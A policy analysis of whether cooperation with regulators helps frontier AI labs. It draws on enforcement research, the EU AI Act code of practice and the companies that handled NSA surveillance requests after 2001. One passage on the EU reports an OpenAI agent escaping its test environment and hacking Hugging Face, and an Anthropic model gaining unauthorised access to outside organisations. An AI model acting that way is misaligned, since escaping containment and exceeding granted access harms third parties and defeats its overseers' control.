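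These results support the use of force but provide little evidence about leniency. The closest evidence on milder measures is a study of air pollution at paper mills, in which notices, penalties and phone calls together improved compliance more than inspections did. The study grouped the three measures, so it does not show what phone calls achieve alone.

Firms do not always notice how regulators treat other firms. Carrigan and Harrington describe a survey of 233 companies whose employees could often recall a fine or prison sentence at another company but generally underestimated how common and how large penalties were. The handful of frontier labs follow each other's disputes closely, so they should be better informed about how regulators treat their competitors.

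Comparing lenient with strict regulators is harder, because officials adapt their style to the firm. At the US Office of Surface Mining, officials in the western region took a cooperative stance with the large companies they oversaw, which employed environmental specialists. Inspectors in the east dealt with small firms that often resisted, and they took legal action more often. If the western mines had better records, the inspectors' style might not be the reason. Scholz's comparison of states may have a similar problem.

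Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, reduced it by comparing closely matched plants. Watson started with about 16,400 plants that received their first surprise OSHA inspection between 2000 and 2015, then paired 3,600 that OSHA fined with 3,600 that it did not, matching them by state, industry, year and characteristics such as size and pay.

Plants with fines below $100 per worker raised employment by nearly 5 per cent at the peak, relative to their matches, and their chance of closing fell by about half. Among plants with larger fines, the chance of closing rose by about 70 per cent and employment fell. The employment effects faded within a few years and were not statistically significant when averaged over the whole period after inspection.

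Watson's explanation is that managers sometimes overlook repairs that would pay for themselves. Builders can often protect workers from lead by washing contaminated clothing, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride requires air filtration and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Because OSHA sets higher fines for graver dangers, the study cannot fully separate the harm done by a fine from the cost of the repair. It also measures how the plants fared, not whether they became safer or more cooperative. For a lab, the comparable question is whether officials want a cheap fix, such as a better filter on one feature, or want it to give up its main product.

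Evidence from Australian nursing homes suggests that fear is not the main reason firms comply. A 1991 study by Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, which Carrigan and Harrington cite, found that the likelihood of detection and the likelihood and severity of punishment had minimal influence on behaviour. Managers seem to have cared more about how inspectors treated people. One American administrator praised a team of inspectors and contrasted them with another agency's nurses, who "always assume the worst". This evidence fits the claim that punishment can demoralise willing firms. It fits less well with the claim that a harsher top sanction makes persuasion work, because managers who ignore the severity of punishment have no reason to respond to a harsher one.

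### Can a regulator seem both tough and fair?

Many studies of inspections and fines do not test responsive regulation itself. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) points out, not every use of escalation or tit-for-tat applies the theory as Ayres and Braithwaite conceived it. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker tried to measure responsive regulation directly by asking Australian firms how they and the competition authority had reacted to each other during investigation and enforcement.

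They distinguished a tit-for-tat version of the theory from one based on restorative justice, which asks offenders to acknowledge harm and repair it. They found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it occurred, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed behaviour and none that it changed attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. A lab cannot count on officials to follow the strategy the theory recommends, since this regulator rarely did.

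Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to ask what firms thought of the authority, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). They wrote to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses in 2004 and 2005, and 999 replied. Allan Fels, who had recently chaired the ACCC, had used the media aggressively to publicise enforcement. His critics said this punished cooperative firms as well as uncooperative ones.

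The researchers could sort 898 of the respondents into three groups. The largest, 46 per cent, saw the ACCC as a threat and rated its fairness poorly. Another 35 per cent saw it as fair but not very threatening, and 19 per cent thought it both tough and fair. After allowing for size, resources, management and previous contact with the ACCC, firms in the tough-and-fair group felt a stronger duty to obey the law than firms that felt threatened, and were less inclined to resist. Day-to-day compliance management was about the same in both groups. Firms that saw the ACCC as fair but unthreatening did less to manage compliance, and their attitudes were no better.

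This supports the combination that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, but the effects were small. Opinions of the ACCC and the other factors together explained 36 per cent of the variation in compliance management and no more than 6 per cent of the variation in each attitude. A firm's resources predicted its compliance management better than its opinion of the regulator did. The survey also relied on firms' own reports at one point in time, so firms already committed to compliance may have thought better of the regulator because of that commitment.

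Some results contradict the theory. Firms that thought enforcement likely and severe felt a stronger duty to obey, although according to the theory open threats erode goodwill. Firms that found the ACCC accommodating managed compliance better but were more inclined to resist the regulator.

### When the regulated reject the charge

Whether punishment makes a firm comply again may depend on whether the firm thinks it did wrong. Gezelius makes this argument in *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019), which combines theories of compliance with ethnographic studies of how people respond to rules. He hypothesizes that tit-for-tat works when regulators can keep the law consistent with the moral views of the people they regulate. Those people have to support what the law requires, accept the lawmaker's authority, and share the law's idea of what makes someone guilty.

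If any of these is missing, punishment looks like an attack, and the people being regulated may unite against the regulator. Regulators can prevent this by becoming closely involved with those they regulate, but Gezelius adds that this requires more competent inspectors. Gezelius offers a hypothesis but does not test it. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, makes the compatible point that an authority people regard as legitimate can usually win compliance without the coercion at the top of its pyramid.

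All three conditions are doubtful in Washington's dealings with frontier labs. A lab may agree that a model should not help people write cyberweapons and still reject the idea that any working jailbreak justifies withdrawing it. Lawyers dispute whether Commerce has any authority over remote access to models. The two sides also lack a shared idea of fault, since testers find jailbreaks in every model they examine, and a careful lab can still have one. An official who treats a jailbreak as proof of recklessness is likely to meet resistance even from a lab that would have fixed it willingly.

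### Missing rungs and unusable sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite themselves warned about gaps in the pyramid. They imagined five offences of rising seriousness and a law with only two punishments, both suited to the third and fourth. The public would find those punishments too harsh for the first two offences, so the regulator could not use them, and too lenient for the fifth. Similarly, a regulator that can only take a broadcaster off the air cannot use that sanction politically except in extreme cases, and broadcasters know it. Firms also benefit from delay when there is nothing between a request and a shutdown. A firm that drags out negotiations postpones its costs and may win concessions, unless the penalties rise while it waits.

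Commerce is different, because its June 2026 letter showed that it will use its most drastic tool. But officials with few intermediate sanctions still have to choose between doing too little and doing too much, so a lab has reason to fear even a small disagreement.

Officials could add some of the missing rungs without new legislation. Commerce could limit a letter to one group of customers or one dangerous capability, if the lab can separate that group or capability from the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe punishments that end sooner if the firm helps carry them out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct. A lab could similarly pay for an outside test of its repaired safeguards, with restrictions ending on a set date if the model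 passes.

The opposite weakness is a sanction that sounds worse than it is. British water pollution inspectors, whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied, could seek only trivial fines, so they hinted at the humiliation of a court appearance and presented prosecution as the inevitable result of defiance. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the more litigious United States, where one determined firm could expose it. Commerce's letter has real force, but its legal basis is uncertain. If a court ruled that giving remote access to a model is not an export, Commerce would lose its main sanction against every lab at once. Both sides therefore have some reason to avoid a lawsuit they might lose.

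The theory also assumes that persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment, which gives regulators a reason to start gently. The reverse is true of an export control letter, which officials can issue quickly, while persuading a lab takes time and technical staff. The main drawback for officials is political, and it depends on how many customers lose a product they rely on.

### Firms that resent being punished

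Ayres and Braithwaite drew on earlier research showing that heavy punishment can produce an organised culture of resistance, in which firms share legal tactics and pass them on to new managers. The Australian survey found a milder sign of this. Firms that had dealt with the ACCC in the previous six years managed compliance more actively than others, but they were also more resistant and more inclined to bend the law to their purposes. The survey cannot show whether contact with the ACCC made firms more resistant or whether resistant firms had attracted its attention.

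One remedy is to escalate slowly and predictably, with warnings and enough time to comply, and to stop punishing when the firm reforms. Replacing penalties with rewards is less promising. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that firms game a regulator's rewards and that punishment is more useful. Regulators can also ask why a firm failed to comply before choosing a response. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, list this among the alternatives to a fixed ladder of sanctions. Asking why would distinguish a lab that hid a flaw from one that disclosed it and disagreed about the remedy.

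### From routine inspections to rare emergencies

Nursing home inspections in Australia in the 1980s gave both sides plenty of time. Inspectors drafted a report, negotiated it, agreed a plan of action, and returned over the next month or two to check progress. After that, the team might not come back for another year or two. A government that believes attackers could exploit a model within days does not have time to escalate through six levels of enforcement.

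Ayres and Braithwaite accept that trying persuasion first fails when a regulator meets a purely profit-seeking firm only once. Frontier labs deal with officials repeatedly, but an emergency that threatens a flagship product can feel like a single encounter, as can happen in Scholz's game. For repeated crises, Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who suggested treating each dispute as a self-contained episode. The parties retaliate within an episode and forgive each other when it ends, but remember how the other side behaved. Under this approach, officials would lift restrictions fully after an emergency but expect more evidence next time from a lab that had misled them.

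Officials can also act quickly without departing from the theory if they separate precaution from punishment. The pyramid is for responding to how firms behave, but a model can be dangerous even when its developer has behaved well. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes starting at the base as a presumption and regards listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. An official could therefore suspend a model within hours because of the danger, say openly that the lab is not at fault, and decide later whether its conduct deserves a penalty. This would also postpone the dispute over guilt that Gezelius warns about, at least until the danger has passed.

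The inspection studies apply to emergencies better than they seem to in one respect, because OSHA enforcement is also rare for most firms. The agency inspects less than 1 per cent of the workplaces under its jurisdiction in a typical year, yet its enforcement influences plants that inspectors have not visited. But these effects appear over years and as averages across thousands of plants, while an emergency involves one lab and one decision, often meant to prevent an attack that has not happened. Officials cannot count the attacks that a withdrawn model would have made possible, as OSHA can count injuries before and after an inspection, so they will find it hard to learn from one crisis whether to be stricter or more lenient in the next.

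## Does a cooperative record buy a company more flexibility?

In Scholz's game, a firm has a reason to comply only if the regulator treats compliant firms better than evasive ones. Nielsen and Parker found little tit-for-tat at the Australian competition authority, so a firm might doubt that regulators reward good behaviour. The best evidence that they do comes from American environmental regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions at thousands of plants, so researchers can compare firms that volunteered something with firms that did not.

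### Faster permits and fewer inspections

A company that wants to build or expand a plant often needs an air or water permit first, and waiting for it can be expensive. *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting* (Decker, 2003) examined how long agencies took to issue these permits and found that plants with fewer instances of noncompliance got permits for major projects sooner. Permit timing is the closest parallel in this research to the timing of a model release, so the result is encouraging for a lab that wants officials to clear its next model quickly. But cleaner plants may also submit better applications or propose less contentious projects, which agencies would process faster regardless of the plants' compliance history. Decker also measured compliance with the law, which a firm can achieve without being friendly to officials.

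The EPA's 33/50 programme is a better test of voluntary cooperation. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Each participant filed a plan, but the EPA could not enforce the targets. The agency called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat companies the same whether or not they joined.

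Innes and Sam (2008) found otherwise in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. They followed 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, allowing for differences in size, emissions, past violations and local politics. By 1995, joining the programme had cut a plant's chance of an inspection in a given year by 26 per cent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. Enforcement actions ranged from notices of violation to criminal charges. Inspectors visited about 30 per cent of the plants in an average year and agencies took action against about 7 per cent, so the reductions come to roughly 8 and 3 percentage points.

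The yearly estimates are uneven. Inspections did not fall until 1993. The estimated cut in enforcement was 31 per cent in 1992 but under 20 per cent in each of the next two years, and those smaller cuts could be due to chance. Under a second method, which counts every inspection rather than only whether a plant had any, the estimated fall in inspections is 37 per cent by 1995.

The EPA may still have meant what it said. The figures include state inspectors as well as federal ones, and a policy statement from headquarters does not control which plant each official visits next. AI labs dealing with Washington face the same difficulty, because an agency's public position on whether cooperation counts is weak evidence of how its staff, or another agency's staff, will behave.

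### Firms that report their own violations

Joining a voluntary programme is easy for careless and careful firms alike, but reporting one's own offence is riskier. Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find a violation through their own checks, report it in writing within 21 days, fix it, usually within 60 days, and take steps to stop it recurring. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003, for offences ranging from missing paperwork to illegal shipments of hazardous waste.

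The policy offers firms smaller penalties but not fewer inspections, and EPA staff disagreed about whether disclosure should make a firm more or less suspect. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, spoke to one inspector who would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed and another who would be more suspicious, reasoning that a firm that errs in one area probably errs in others. A former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

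To find out which view prevailed, Toffel and Short paired each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They compared the two groups for up to five years. They also tracked releases of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as from ruptured tanks, to see whether the disclosing firms deserved any relief they got.

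| Facilities that disclosed | Inspections, compared with similar non-disclosers | Abnormal toxic releases, compared with similar non-disclosers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations or enforcement actions | No detectable change | 7% fewer, which could be chance |

Inspectors therefore eased their scrutiny of the firms whose performance improved and kept watching the others. The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), keeps the broader conclusion that officials shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed, and that those firms' better performance justified the shift.

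But the benefit was modest. The average facility in the sample had 0.64 air inspections a year, so a 17 per cent cut amounts to about one fewer inspection every nine years. The figures for toxic releases come from the companies' own reports, and a firm that has just promised to behave better has some incentive to classify an accident in its own favour.

### Do better firms simply cooperate more?

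Suppose a plant hires a diligent environmental manager, who uncovers old violations, reports them and replaces the leaking tanks. Inspectors notice that the plant is better run and visit less often. Disclosure and lighter inspection then go together, even though the disclosure did not cause the inspectors to visit less. This is a selection problem, because better-run firms may both cooperate more and deserve less scrutiny.

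Toffel and Short's matching reduces the problem of unmeasured differences between facilities but doesn't remove it. Their disclosing and non-disclosing facilities had followed similar trends in the two years beforehand, but past inspections wouldn't show that a plant had just hired a new manager. Innes and Sam tested whether unmeasured traits that led firms to join 33/50 also affected how often agencies inspected or punished them, and found no evidence that they did. They did find that such traits affected pollution, and after correcting for them, credited the programme with a cut equal to more than 45 per cent of participants' 1990 emissions. They also cite an earlier study by Vidovic and Khanna, in which the programme's effect on pollution disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes over time.

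In 33/50, selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. In 1989 and 1990, agencies had taken enforcement action against 42 per cent of the firms that joined, compared with 10 per cent of those that stayed out. Part of that gap reflects size, because participants had about seven times as many employees on average. But after allowing for size, Innes and Sam estimate that a previous enforcement action raised the chance of joining by 12 percentage points, so firms with more to gain from relief were more likely to seek it. Some of them may have joined after an unusually bad spell, and inspectors would probably have eased off later even if they had not joined.

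A regulator deciding where to send inspectors only needs to know whether firms that volunteer bad news are safer than others, not why. A company deciding whether to volunteer bad news needs to know whether doing so will change how officials treat it. Toffel and Short's results suggest that disclosure probably will not change how officials treat a company with recent violations.

### Promises that firms keep when someone is watching

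Rewarding cooperative firms with fewer inspections has a drawback, because inspections are part of what makes firms keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on American facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when firms that commit to policing themselves follow through. Firms were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Firms with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

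Writing about the study, Ruvinsky says that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than "their shaking fists", and quotes Short's view that activists can provide another set of eyes. Selection bias affects this study too, because regulators do not choose at random which firms to watch.

The two papers are compatible. Inspectors still visited disclosing firms with clean records, though less often, and those firms improved during that time. But a regulator that kept rewarding good firms with less scrutiny would eventually lose the information it needs to identify them.

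Regulators can reward firms in other ways. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, offered participants more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits, but also let them report less often. A regulator could similarly give a frontier lab more time to repair a fault, let it choose the remedy, or restrict one feature instead of a whole model, while testing continued as before. Any such system gives officials discretion, and Carrigan and Harrington warn that the discretion needed to target enforcement exposes a regulator to more pressure from interest groups.

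The finding about threats is relevant to the American voluntary framework for frontier models, because Kessler has warned labs not to stay out of it. If labs resemble the polluters in Short and Toffel's sample, commitments they make under that warning are less likely to change what they do, and officials have more reason to check that labs keep them.

### Goodwill and checked performance

A regulator's trust in a company can rest on goodwill or on checked performance. With goodwill, officials believe the company means well because its executives take their calls, speak in favour of regulation and have been helpful before. With checked performance, officials have seen what the company did, or have tested its claims and found them true. Officials can rely on goodwill quickly in an emergency, even during a phone call. Trust based on checked performance takes longer to build, but it survives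 a change of personnel better because someone new can read the results.

Most of this research supports the second kind. Decker found that plants with fewer violations on file got permits faster. In Toffel and Short's sample, admitting an offence did not reduce inspections for firms with bad records, although the admission was burdensome and looked like good faith. They explain this with signalling theory, in which a signal distinguishes good firms from bad ones only if sending it is too burdensome for the bad ones. Disclosing an offence is more burdensome than signing a code of conduct, but both good and bad firms did it, so inspectors needed their records to tell them apart.

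The 33/50 results are the best evidence for goodwill. Innes and Sam found that participants had fewer inspections than their plants' emissions and past violations would predict. Some of this reduction may have been a reward for signing up. But between 70 and 85 per cent of the programme's effect on pollution came in 1992, and inspections fell only from 1993, so inspectors could have seen results before making fewer visits. The drop in enforcement is harder to explain this way, because enforcement had already fallen in 1992.

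Reputation can also distort how officials interpret a disclosure. Toffel and Short cite research showing that people read ambiguous signals as confirming what they already believe. An inspector who expects the worst of a firm may take its confession as proof of that view. The inspectors in their study turned out to be right about which firms to scrutinize less, but they had years of recorded violations to draw on.

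Officials have no comparable record for frontier models. A useful one would show how soon the lab reported each flaw, whether its account was accurate, and whether the fix held when CAISI or another tester tried to break it again. Counting jailbreaks would not work, because even careful labs' models have them. A lab that delays a product at officials' request, as OpenAI did in its staged release of GPT-5.6, makes a real sacrifice and so shows that it is willing to cooperate, but the delay is not evidence that the model's safeguards work.

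Like the studies of inspections and fines, this research covers routine enforcement. A record that earns a company 23 per cent fewer inspections might make little difference in an emergency.

### The European bargain

The European Commission set out terms in advance, whereas American firms had to infer from officials' behavior what cooperation would earn them. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes measures that a provider can take to meet its duties under the AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

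The European Commission told providers that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the code, which would give signatories more predictability and less paperwork. Bristows, a law firm, also describes an informal grace period until 2 August 2026, during which the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, would work with signatories collaboratively. The Commission's guidelines warned that providers that had not signed might receive more requests for information, because officials would know less about how they were complying. The Commission is offering to trust companies more if they let officials check how they comply.

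Deloitte notes that the Commission published its list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal was lawful, but Meta still had to obey the Act.

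The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It used the mildest of these powers first, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

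There is a little evidence that past cooperation affected who received the first AI Act letters. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the copyright questions were aimed especially at providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summaries of their training data. Skipping those talks is not the same as refusing the code, so this does not show how the office has treated Meta.

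Signing did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from receiving formal information requests from the EU AI Office about incidents involving their models that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent the requests. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

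The Commission also took a harsher tone in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for these providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier also said that officials were in close contact with both companies. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning them.

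Some European politicians thought the regulator had relied too much on the companies. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI may have told the office privately without Benifei knowing, but his complaint shows how quickly cooperation can lose political support when outsiders cannot see it.

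So far the European evidence fits the American studies. Officials accepted voluntary disclosure as a starting point and asked for more when it fell short. They have not gone beyond asking questions, but that may not be because the companies signed the code. The AI Act gives the Commission intermediate steps that American officials lack, and the Commission had held its powers for only a few weeks. Meta's refusal to sign cannot yet serve as a comparison, because the two incidents that prompted the toughest questions both involved signatories. The Commission's offer to signatories covered how it would supervise them but not how it would respond to an emergency, and the Commission kept the power to recall their models.

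## How did companies fare that accepted or refused earlier security requests?

The closest precedents for an urgent federal demand on an AI lab come from surveillance and criminal investigation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials asked phone companies, internet companies and eventually Apple for help that some of the companies' lawyers doubted was lawful. Several phone companies agreed at once, Yahoo made the government take the matter to a secret court, and Apple publicly fought the request.

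### The phone companies that helped

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain international calls and emails without warrants, along with bulk records of calls and internet traffic. Such surveillance inside the United States normally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the agency's Inspector General, gives the most detailed account of how the NSA recruited companies. The former contractor Edward Snowden leaked the draft, which refers to the companies only by letter.

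NSA staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary, as the agency had told academic cryptographers when it asked in the 1980s to review their papers. The companies' answers varied more than the public debate later suggested.

| Company | What the NSA asked for | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Calls, emails and bulk records, October 2001 | Agreed within days and helped until January 2007 |
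| C | The same, October 2001 | Agreed within days; in June 2003 asked for a written legal opinion and a directive to comply, and got a letter directing it to comply that August |
| D | Support for the programme, September 2002 | Gave minimal help, including some email content for about eight months |
| E | Call records for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics | Chief executive agreed, but the general counsel later decided against it |
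| F | Email content, October 2002 | Asked for the attorney general's certification, then stayed out over liability |
| G | Support for the programme, April 2003 | General counsel wanted outside legal advice, and the NSA gave up |

Companies A, B and C gave the NSA access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the country. They started collecting on the promise that letters would follow. In the first letters, dated 16 October, the agency's director, Michael Hayden, wrote that the president had authorised the help and that the attorney general agreed it was legal.

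Federal wiretap law already offered firmer protection. A company that helps with surveillance is immune from lawsuits if the attorney general certifies in writing that the law requires no warrant and that the help is required. The attorney general sent A, B and C such a certification on 24 January 2006, more than four years after they began helping and only after *The New York Times* had exposed part of the programme. A week later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers. Dozens more lawsuits followed against AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. The possible damages were enormous because wiretap law allows $10,000 or more for each person affected.

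A careful lawyer could also have noticed a change in the earlier letters. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the bulk collection of internet records was illegal, and the attorney general did not sign that month's authorisation. The NSA's letters of 12 March cited the White House counsel's approval instead of the attorney general's. Bush withdrew the authority for that collection a week later.

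In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the AT&T case. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. It required courts to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request describing the activity as authorised by the president and "determined to be lawful". The Act did not specify who must have made that determination, so it covered the 2004 letters too. The attorney general could also certify that a company had never given the alleged help, and the court could not reveal which kind of certification it had received. The judge dismissed the cases under the Act in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in October 2012.

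The companies won, but they needed a change in the law that nobody could have promised them in 2001. A lab that withdraws or alters a model after a phone call from officials could likewise have to justify its decision to customers with only its own notes as evidence of the request.

### What outsiders learned, and when

Many people inside the government knew about the programme, but hardly anyone outside it did. The NSA cleared more than 3,000 people, including 60 from Congress, but the White House did not allow the agency's own inspector general to be cleared until August 2002. Most of the staff who ran the collection could not read the authorisation they were carrying out, and an internal investigation blamed this for two early violations. Hayden briefed the surveillance court's chief judge in January 2002, but the other judges were not briefed until January 2006. The court never ruled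 on whether the original programme was legal, because neither the government nor any company brought it a case that raised the question.

After the 2005 exposure, one company told the NSA that it would rather hand over call records under a court order. The surveillance court signed one in May 2006. The company's request thus led to tighter oversight without interrupting collection. The NSA kept essentially the same authority, but fewer people could see the records, and the agency had to report more to the Justice Department.

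The government lost far more when it moved the content of calls and emails to court orders in January 2007. The number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses it monitored fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and the NSA considered the paperwork unsustainable. Formal process can be so slow that officials look for a way around it, and in this case they persuaded Congress to change the law that August.

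A court order also did not guarantee that the collection was lawful. The public learned of the phone records order in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a copy that Snowden had leaked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court, after hearing both sides, held that the law had never authorised collection on that scale. Congress ended it the next month, with a six-month transition. The company had protected itself by asking to be compelled, but its customers waited nine years for the collection to be corrected.

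Official disclosure was just as slow. The 2008 Act that gave the companies immunity also ordered a review by the inspectors general of the agencies involved, who published an *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The government did not declassify the existence of the bulk collection until December 2013, according to the Justice Department's *The Department of Justice Releases Additional Documents Concerning Collection Activities*. The department's Office of the Inspector General released part of its classified review after *The New York Times* sued for it.

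### Qwest's refusal and the claim of retaliation

Qwest, a Denver phone company, is the best-known company to have refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was convicted in April 2007 of 19 counts of insider trading for selling $52 million of stock while he knew the company was struggling to meet its targets. In his defence, Nacchio said he had expected Qwest to win large classified contracts. He also claimed that Qwest lost that work because he had refused an improper request from the NSA.

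CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* reports from court papers that Nacchio attended a meeting at NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001 about a $100 million project. Another subject came up, which censors blacked out throughout the file, and Nacchio repeatedly refused to go along because he thought the request was illegal. In July the agency gave other companies a contract he had expected to win. Nacchio's lawyer, Herbert Stern, had said in 2006 that the government wanted customers' phone records without a warrant or court approval.

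Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*, reporting Stern's statement, placed the refusal after the September 11 attacks, while the court papers put it almost seven months before them. Both could be true if the NSA asked twice, but a request made in February 2001 cannot have been part of a programme that Bush authorised that October.

Prosecutors answered that Qwest had not been shut out completely, because it was one of more than a dozen vendors to the alliance that won the July contract. The 2007 emptywheel blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* notes that this filing did not deny that the NSA had asked for something Qwest considered illegal. The post judges that the record supports Nacchio's account of the request, but finds it unclear whether Qwest lost the contract because it refused.

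No court decided whether the government had retaliated. The trial judge barred the retaliation argument, and in *United States v. Nacchio* (2008) an appeals panel agreed that the classified evidence could not have cleared Nacchio even if everything he said about it was true. The panel reasoned that an executive who trades on both secret good news and secret bad news has "violated the law in two respects, not none". It ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full appeals court reinstated the conviction, according to Business Crimes Bulletin's *En Banc Tenth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Qwest CEO* (2009). Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request* reported that in a separate civil case, the director of national intelligence tried to block evidence about the contracts as state secrets.

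The conviction is therefore no evidence of retaliation, but it does not disprove it. The inspector general's draft gives a little reason to doubt that there was any, since it records no penalty for companies E, F and G. But the draft is the NSA's own account of whether its surveillance followed the rules, and the inspector general had no particular reason to examine who won computer contracts. A lab that refuses a request and later loses government work could likewise have a plausible grievance and no access to the records that would prove it.

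### Yahoo in the secret court

The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies to help with surveillance of people believed to be abroad. Officials first held informal talks with Yahoo, and understood that it would not comply without a court order. They served the company with directives on 8 November, and its lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, refused the same day.

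Zwillinger's letter, attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen*, a Justice Department official's statement to the court, is mostly about the constitutional right against unreasonable searches. It also makes the practical point that the Act's protection for companies was due to expire in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. Yahoo had seen the lawsuits against the phone carriers and wanted a court order, which would carry its own immunity, before it helped.

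The government asked the court to compel Yahoo, and after five months of argument the court did so in a 98-page opinion on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyer, Zwillinger, could read a censored copy at the Justice Department but could not take notes on the page that described the help Yahoo had to give. On 5 May officials demanded a written answer by six that evening. Zwillinger called the deadline "odd" after months of litigation and got one more day. Yahoo then said it would not start complying until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during an appeal.

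The Justice Department responded with its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, which asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still had not complied 24 hours later. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and more than $7 billion after twelve. The court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo began to comply while it appealed. The Justice Department later defended the request as a way to enforce a lawful order, according to the NZ Herald.

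Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008, but it got several things the phone companies had not. The review court accepted that a company could argue on behalf of its customers' privacy rights. It upheld the directives partly because of specific safeguards, which it had to examine and describe. The lower court had also based its ruling on assumptions about how officials chose their targets, and had given the government two weeks to confirm them.

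The Justice Department noted in a 2014 press release, *Statement by the U.S. Department of Justice*, that the FISA Amendments Act kept many of these safeguards and added others, including a requirement that a judge make a finding before the government could target an American abroad. Yahoo's appeal cannot have produced those provisions, because Bush signed the Act six weeks before the review court ruled.

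The loss also hurt other companies. With the court's permission, officials showed other technology firms documents from the case to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A company that challenges a weak legal theory and loses can make it harder for its competitors to resist.

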